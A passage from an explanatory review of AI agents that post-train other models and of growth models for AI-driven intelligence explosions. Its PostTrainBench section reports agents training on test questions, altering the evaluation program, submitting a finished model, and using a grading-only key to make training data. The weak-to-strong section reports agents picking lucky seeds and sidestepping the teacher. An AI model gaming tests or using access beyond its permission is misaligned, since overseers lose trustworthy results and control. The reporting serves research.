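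In later rounds, the agents raised the system's internal test score to a record 0.93–0.94, and the score on equation puzzles from a long-standing limit of about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The contest score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85, so the next search policy targeted changes that would improve it even if they lowered the internal score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery by the system, though it was helped by fixed instructions to trust the contest score and watch for differences between the two. The contest score also guided the search, so it may slightly overstate how well the final model would do on new puzzles.

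### Does the test set the ceiling?

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can improve only as far as the test used to score it allows. The loop keeps the candidates that score higher, so it can't pick out better ones once they all score about the same. The researchers' own searches stalled this way when the test stayed fixed.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves the evaluators as well. The evaluators stay fixed between scheduled checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace an old one if it does better on a set of real examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores.

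The researchers tried this on AI agents that write research papers. Four AI reviewers, one of which came from the system itself, accepted or rejected the papers. An agent from a search with a fixed evaluator had an average acceptance rate of 21.8%, compared with 38.8% for one from about the same amount of search with changing evaluators. The better test clearly helped, but five times as much search raised the rate to only 40.5%, so the gains levelled off here too. Longer search helped more on mathematical proofs, raising the average mark from 3.73 to 4.33 out of 7. A hand-built system still earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of problems against 48.3%.

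The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a weak test is one of several possible limits. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench also doubled the original score on Polyglot, a test that wasn't used to select it. A test can also stop being useful long before anyone reaches its maximum score, as the internal score did in A-Evolve-Training. R-Zero's questions became harder as the Solver improved, but the Solver still declined.

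If another method or model does better on the same benchmark, a plateau comes from the method rather than from a saturated benchmark. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed while training on the true answers was still improving results, so the reward was at fault. On-Policy Self-Training levelled off at 46% on MMLU, but the benchmark was far from saturated, since the same model scores 69.9% without any of this training when allowed to reason before answering.

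R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter Solver peaked at 49 to 50 points, close to the 50.6 it averaged after training on problems with human-checked answers, while an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.7. The peak therefore probably reflects the limits of the smaller model under this kind of training, but the method itself caused the drop in round four.

Saturation is more plausible on GSM8K, the collection of school-level word problems. On-Policy Self-Training raised a larger Gemma model's score on it from 84.4% to 93.0%, and training with human-written questions and answers reached 93.4%. Further progress would hardly show up on such a test. In the Nemotron contest, the top scores of 0.86 and 0.87 could mean that the remaining puzzles are very hard, that some have faulty answers, or that all the entrants used similar methods. Four more rounds on the same contest would not show which explanation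 is right, but a new set of harder puzzles with carefully checked answers might.

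## Can AI agents train other models, and has that sped up AI development?

A-Evolve-Training automated post-training for a single contest. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) more broadly tests many AI agents on this kind of work under the same limits. Each agent can run code and search the web, and it decides what a smaller model learns from. It therefore acts as a teacher, although nobody rewarded it for its students' progress.

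### One small model and ten hours

In each run, the agent gets a base model (one with pretraining but no post-training), a target test, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, are each paired with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The agent starts without code or training data and may use any method, but it must not train on the test questions, change the evaluation program or substitute another model for the one it was given.

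In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove test problems and began training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file that had broken the evaluation, and then trained again on up to 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and using Claude cost $4.62.

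The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where s<sub>official</sub> is the average score of the versions that the models' makers post-trained themselves, and s<sub>base</sub> is the average score of the base models. A test on which the makers' own post-training achieved little therefore counts for more. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has three times the weight of BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly.

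The table shows percentages averaged over the four base models. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026). The "with examples" column is for base models that were given a few solved examples in the prompt but no further training.

| Test | Base | Base, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 (March) | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol (November) | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
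| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

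Models trained by Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, scored 23.2%, about three times the base models' score. But base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. The trained models beat untrained models given such examples by 5.1 points, and that entire lead came from one test, BFCL. On four of the other six tests, the trained models did no better than the untrained models with examples.

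Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going further would probably require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. GPT-5.6 Sol has passed 30% and beats the prompted base models on every test. It has closed about two thirds of the gap between the base models and the makers' versions, while Opus 4.6 closed just over a third. AIME accounts for a third of the gap that GPT-5.6 Sol has left.

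Small differences in scores between papers mean little. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent instead of 23.2%. GPT-5.4 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, scored 20.2% in the March paper, 19.0% in *TrainExplorer* and 23.2% in a third paper, which used a different processor. The base models and the makers' versions average 7.5% and 51.1% in all three, so the tests and weights appear to be the same. A rise of 13 points is well outside the variation between papers. None of these tables includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current score is probably higher.

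### Where the agents beat the makers

By March, agent-trained models had outscored their makers' own versions in three cases. On BFCL, an agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent-trained SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for its maker's version. On GPQA, an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and Google's version scored 31%, a difference of about nine questions out of 448 on a test where guessing gets 25%.

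The BFCL results are impressive because the agents had ten GPU-hours, while the makers' post-training takes thousands. But the makers were building assistants that also have to hold conversations, work in several languages and refuse dangerous requests, all of which an agent can ignore when it prepares a model for one test. Function calling also suits this approach because the model mostly has to learn an exact format.

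### Training on the test

An agent judged by the test score of the model it trains can raise that score without improving the model. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the evaluation program to inflate its results, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and had a language model inspect every run's code and data. A run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

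The agents clearly understood the rules, and many referred to them while planning, but the inspections still found 23 cases of training on test material, by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench grading criteria and wrote training data to match them. In another run, after its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the maker's finished model and admitted this in a code comment.

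GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a key to OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for grading. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it couldn't use the key to generate training data. It then spent hours on training attempts that produced garbled text, and at around the seventh hour it used the key to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. Some violations may have been a different kind of mistake, because the public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data and this agent often failed to notice the error.

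Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways around the rules. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations. How a developer trains its models may matter as much as how capable they are. The counts also depend on an inspector that can miss violations or report false ones, and any contamination it missed would make the scores in the table too high.

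### Borrowed experience

Agents often lose time to errors that an experienced engineer would avoid. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides agents with such an engineer's knowledge as instructions and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating, and planning the next experiment. For example, the agent must check how the test formats its questions before building a dataset, and try a short training run before a long one.

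These instructions raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.1% to 19.6%. Much of the benefit came from fewer technical failures. The agent's evaluation commands failed 22.8% of the time without the evaluation instructions, compared with 7.6% with the full set. On one base model, the agent scored 32.6% with all the instructions, 26.7% with none, and only 20.2% with all but the training instructions. Either the parts of the instructions depend heavily on one another or results vary a lot from run to run.

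Agents also tend to stick with their first idea. In the March experiments, almost all of them relied on training models to imitate written examples, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. *TrainExplorer* addresses this by having a planning agent list possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Each experiment then changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused an improvement. With the model GLM-5.2, this raised the score from 31.7% to 39.0%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol scored without such help. On the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8%. Removing the library lowered that score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

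In both systems, much of the improvement came from knowledge people had already written down. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates many post-training tasks, so that a model can learn how to do post-training from records of earlier attempts. This would make the agent more like a trained teacher.

Training a student would not yet create a chain of models training models, because the student must also be able to take over the agent's job. The students in PostTrainBench have at most 4 billion parameters. Even Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has far more, performed poorly when Yu and colleagues tried it as the agent.

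### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can run only a few experiments in ten hours, so its results depend heavily on which ones it picks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of H100 time. The eight tasks are unpublished and include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard for comparison.

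The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

The models' final scores show no acceleration, even though the previous result looks like strong evidence of it. The scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

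The two trends can both be right because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 0.1 higher reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A model that always scores 0.2 higher reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, though its final score is 1.2 compared with 1.1. On curves of this shape, if final scores grow at a constant percentage rate, the multiplier doubles faster and faster. This may explain part of the change since December.

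A high multiplier helps a laboratory get a known improvement sooner, but going beyond what its experts can achieve requires higher final scores.

To assess originality, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most successful ones combined known methods. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either. But the models were worse than the best experts at checking whether an improvement was due to chance. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

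The tasks are also easier than most research, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the model always knows what it is being scored on. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so a laboratory could pay for about thirty attempts by the model instead of one by a person.

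### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic gave its agents an open research question: how can a strong model learn as much as possible from a teacher weaker than itself? The question stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, and the only labels it could train on came from the weak teacher. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

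$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings through a forum, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours in total, and the effort cost about $18,000.

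The contest was uneven because the agents put in more hours and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and see the test score each time, which makes it easy to settle on a method that happens to suit those test questions. Wen and colleagues list repeatedly picking lucky random seeds as one of the agents' tricks.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code, the latter about twice the human result. Their second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. Anthropic then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes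 this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it scored 0.78 in the original experiment, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract the strong model's own judgments well enough. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

Some agents looked for ways around the problem, as agents did in PostTrainBench. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, without using the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the student was supposed to judge them. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

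How people organised the work made a large difference. When all nine agents started without a suggested direction, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Making them follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, then planning, then writing code also held them back. Opus 4.6 worked better when it could run a small trial before committing to a plan. Written procedures did help in *AutoTrainess*, but those mostly prevented technical errors, whereas Anthropic's workflow set the order of the research.

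In another study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in models' behaviour. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the 28 humans had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals.

### What the laboratories report

All these experiments use small models, clear scores and a few days of work. They don't show whether frontier companies now make faster progress, and most of the public evidence on that comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the most advanced models were helping to develop their successors. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was automating a large amount of their research and development.

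In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

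The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, since one concerns the rate of progress and the other its causes. AI could be responsible for much of the recent improvement while the overall rate stays the same, if other sources of improvement are contributing less. Outsiders can't check either statement properly. The research organisation RAND pointed out in October 2026 that there is no systematic reporting on the subject.

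### Why automating 80% of the work is not enough

Even reliable figures on the share of work done by AI would not reveal how much faster development has become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and the whole is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work k times faster,

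$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

| Share of the work automated | Automated work 10 times faster | Automated work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

With 80% of the work automated, even infinitely fast AI would make the project only five times faster. Automating another 15% of the work nearly doubles the project's speed, even if the tools are no faster than before.

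The automated share has to be measured in time, and companies rarely publish that figure. If AI writes 80% of the code but programming takes up only 30 of the 100 days, the automated part accounts for 24 days. Doing that part ten times faster saves 21.6 days, and the project speeds up by a factor of 1.3. Checking the AI's work also takes time. If people in the first example need 12 days to review what the AI produced in 8, the project takes 40 days and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.5.

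Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs. Faster programming doesn't shorten that wait, but choosing better experiments does. Suppose 10 of the 20 unchanged days are training runs, and an AI needs 2.3 times less processor time to get the same result, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal's tasks. The project then takes 22.3 days instead of 28, and the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.5.

The calculation can also understate AI's contribution because it assumes the work itself stays the same. Anthropic's nine agents tried many ideas that two researchers would never have had time for. If some of those ideas are good, the benefit is a better result rather than a shorter schedule.

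A speed-up of 3.6 is a one-time gain, like the gain from a fixed teacher. The next project of the same size also takes 28 days, unless AI takes over more of the work or gets faster at its share. If the next improvement of similar value requires 3.6 times as much work, it takes 100 days again. Google DeepMind's steady index could therefore mean that AI saves little time, or that it saves a lot of time on problems that are getting harder. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how much labour and compute each improvement required, with and without AI.

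## Under what conditions would progress keep accelerating?

When AI takes over research, better AI supplies more research effort, but each further improvement usually takes more effort to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Most current models use an equation from the economics of growth to compare the two.

### From Good's argument to an equation

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes this passage and notes that the argument implicitly repeats the step, with the second machine designing a third, and so on. But a loop can repeat without speeding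 up. If each machine does design work twice as fast as the last, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the one before, every generation takes 50% longer than the previous one.

The equation that researchers now use to compare the two effects comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. In the form used by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, but with L for research effort, it is

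$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

- A is the level of the software, meaning how much research work AI can do on a given set of chips. The left-hand side is its growth rate, such as 5% a month.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers, human or artificial.
- λ measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
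- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research effort increases.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, L does not depend on A. If AI did all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling A would double L, and the growth rate would be proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. The growth rate would then rise as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Laboratories already report that AI speeds up their work, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

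If λ is 1 and r is 1.25, then β is 0.8, and each doubling of the software takes 2<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.74 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so the doubling takes 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long, or 13% less time. If λ is still 1 but r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 19% more time than the one before. The table shows both cases, and the borderline between them, when the first doubling takes 100 days.

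| Days for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubling 2 | 119 | 100 | 87 |
| Doubling 3 | 141 | 100 | 76 |
| Doubling 5 | 200 | 100 | 57 |
| Doubling 10 | 476 | 100 | 29 |
| First ten together | 2,461 | 1,000 | 579 |
| All doublings | No limit | No limit | 773 |

Ten doublings improve the software about 1,000-fold, which takes 1.6 years in the right-hand column and 6.7 years in the left-hand one. With r at 1.25, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit within about 7.7 times the length of the first, because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion. The 10-day rounds that shrank by a fifth each time never added up to more than 50 days for the same reason.

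### Why the faster case has to end

At r = 1.25, the fiftieth doubling would take less than three hours, but the equation would stop being realistic long before then.

One reason is that software can't keep improving forever. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, which limits how capable the best one can be. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards 0. They see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, and they note that training the largest AI systems already takes about 100 times as many calculations as a human brain is roughly estimated to perform while growing to adulthood. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could achieve it.

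The other reason is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model arrives only after people or machines have designed, trained and tested it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a quantity can't grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Even a fixed day of testing in every round rules that out, but growth can still accelerate. An AI system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is accelerating, but if the pattern continues it never reaches infinity. The essay describes a plausible path in which progress accelerates while machines replace people, continues at a fast but constant percentage rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

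Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Progress can also speed up for a while as AI learns to do more kinds of research work, because research effort then grows faster than A. A few years of acceleration would therefore not prove that r is above 1.

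### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by measuring how many times software doubled for each doubling of human effort. A simple method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues compared this ratio with the results of fitting the whole equation.

| Field | Simple ratio | Fitted r | 90% range |
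|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, per unit of data | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

(The range for chess follows from a standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers have little in common with language models.

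The chess estimate uses the best data. The researchers measured the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, at more than 250 points in time, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. The fitted value is only a third of that, because the simple ratio is reliable only if both quantities have been growing steadily together.

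For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting how many people had written relevant papers. This count leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. It also leaves out growth in the compute available for experiments, so researchers may get credit for progress that came from better hardware. When the team applied the equation to productivity in the whole US economy, they could not even confirm from the data that more research had led to faster growth.

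Eth and Davidson started from these estimates and raised them for two reasons. First, the data mostly cover efficiency, meaning the same result for less compute, and omit new abilities. Counting those might double r. Second, improvements made after training, such as better tools for an agent, multiply the benefit of better training and might double r again. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. Both adjustments are informal judgments, and without them the evidence would be about evenly split between r being above 1 and below 1.

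They also discussed how a shortage of compute for experiments could lower r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r after accounting for this shortage, and puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at roughly 50%. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the 50% figure doesn't account for regulation or other efforts to slow the loop.

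In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. Their own estimate of r for language models is among the higher ones, at 1.89 with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The likely values of r are so close to 1 that more analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle whether it is above or below that threshold, which is why they call for experiments.

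### A 2026 estimate with two conditions

In the equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist in the field. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and a shortage of work on one task slows all of the research. For progress to keep accelerating in this model, AI must quickly learn to do more of the tasks, or those that only people can do will limit the pace. It must also quickly get more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise the same chips will do the same total amount of work, spread over more and more tasks.

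Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the amount of AI work a chip can do at a fixed quality doubles about 1.33 times a year, while the staff of leading laboratories doubles about 1.24 times. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The same simple calculation gave a result three times too high for chess, and the two growth rates used here cover different periods.

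For the range of tasks, the estimate uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates, from how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more training compute, the estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The high figure depends on those 96 tasks resembling AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

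Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure is close to Forethought's 50%, but this is weak confirmation because both draw on much the same kind of historical data. A more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the combinations. Knowing exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Acceleration was sustained in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

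### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. A million AI researchers might have excellent ideas and still have to wait for hardware to test them on. If experiments are essential, the loop speeds up only until they become the bottleneck.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory uses 2% more compute per researcher as a result, σ is 2. If it uses only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5, which means the laboratory needs the two in fairly fixed proportions. The table shows how many times faster research becomes when a laboratory adds researchers but not compute for experiments, using the standard formula with equal weight on both inputs.

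| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and other inputs is below 1, adding researchers can only speed up progress to a limit. If it is exactly 1, there is no limit, but extra researchers contribute less. For example, with r at 1.25 and equal weights on the inputs, the loop behaves as if r were 0.625, so progress slows down. If the elasticity is above 1, the original condition applies, and progress keeps accelerating as long as r exceeds 1.

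The limit on the pace of progress can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through the case in the second column and finds a limit of about 30 times today's pace. Such a bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but by then AI software could be improving as much in two weeks as it now does in a year.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers depending on what they counted as compute.

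The first estimate uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated σ is 2.58. At that value, researchers and chips would easily substitute for each other, and acceleration would be possible.

The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies did not shift their spending from experiments to people. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments. Progress would then keep accelerating only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and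 Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which of the two versions is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume that the number of large experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

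Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the compute objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find mistakes before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and focus on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions for an existing model.

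The first two replies are weaker if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. When better algorithms let a laboratory train larger models on the same chips, the experiments also grow, so the laboratory can't run more of them. Predicting large results from small runs gives a one-time gain, unless AI keeps getting better at it. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. The ability to choose good experiments would therefore have to keep improving. TasteVal found that this ability improved rapidly, but only on small tasks.

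In July 2026, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarised the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). Acceleration might end because data, experiments or compute run short, or because AI becomes good at improving algorithms but not much else. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up improvements in algorithms, which is close to what r measures.

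The objection is also weaker if the number of chips grows. Forethought puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 75% if AI also improves chip designs, and at about 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well. But those loops include factories and new manufacturing equipment, which take years to build, so progress could be slow at first even if it keeps accelerating.

### What a better teacher would have to add

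A teacher that helps every model learn faster increases θ, the constant that sets the overall speed. Suppose a new teacher halves the time for each doubling in the r = 0.8 case above. The doublings now take 50, 59, 71, 84 and 100 days. The fifth takes as long as the first did without the teacher, and later doublings continue to lengthen at the same rate as before. The teacher gives a large one-time gain but doesn't change r.

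To change the trend, the teacher has to improve along with the software. If its effect on learning speed grows in proportion to A<sup>τ</sup>, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ+τ−β</sup>, and the condition for acceleration becomes

$$\frac{\lambda + \tau}{\beta} > 1$$

When r = 0.8, τ must exceed 0.25, so each doubling of the software must make teaching at least 19% more effective, on top of the extra research effort it provides.

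Progress could keep accelerating if each student became a better teacher than the one that taught it, or if it reduced the resources needed to train the next teacher. Those savings eventually run out, because even if training a teacher took no resources, the rest of the round would still take the same amount. Further acceleration would then require teachers to keep improving, but those that work by removing wasted practice eventually have little left to remove.

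The ten optimizers that trained one another met the condition for a while, because they were learning the skill that the next round needed. By contrast, SOAR's teachers improved at teaching but not at solving, and VeLO could not train its own successor. In such cases, progress at the main task may add little or nothing to τ.

The round-by-round scores of language models do not provide an estimate of τ either, because the teacher and student changed together in R-Zero and On-Policy Self-Training. A smaller gain in a later round could mean a worse teacher or a student with less left to learn. Having each round's teacher train a fresh copy of the same student, with the same compute, would separate the two effects.

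## What faults can a teaching loop create or pass on?

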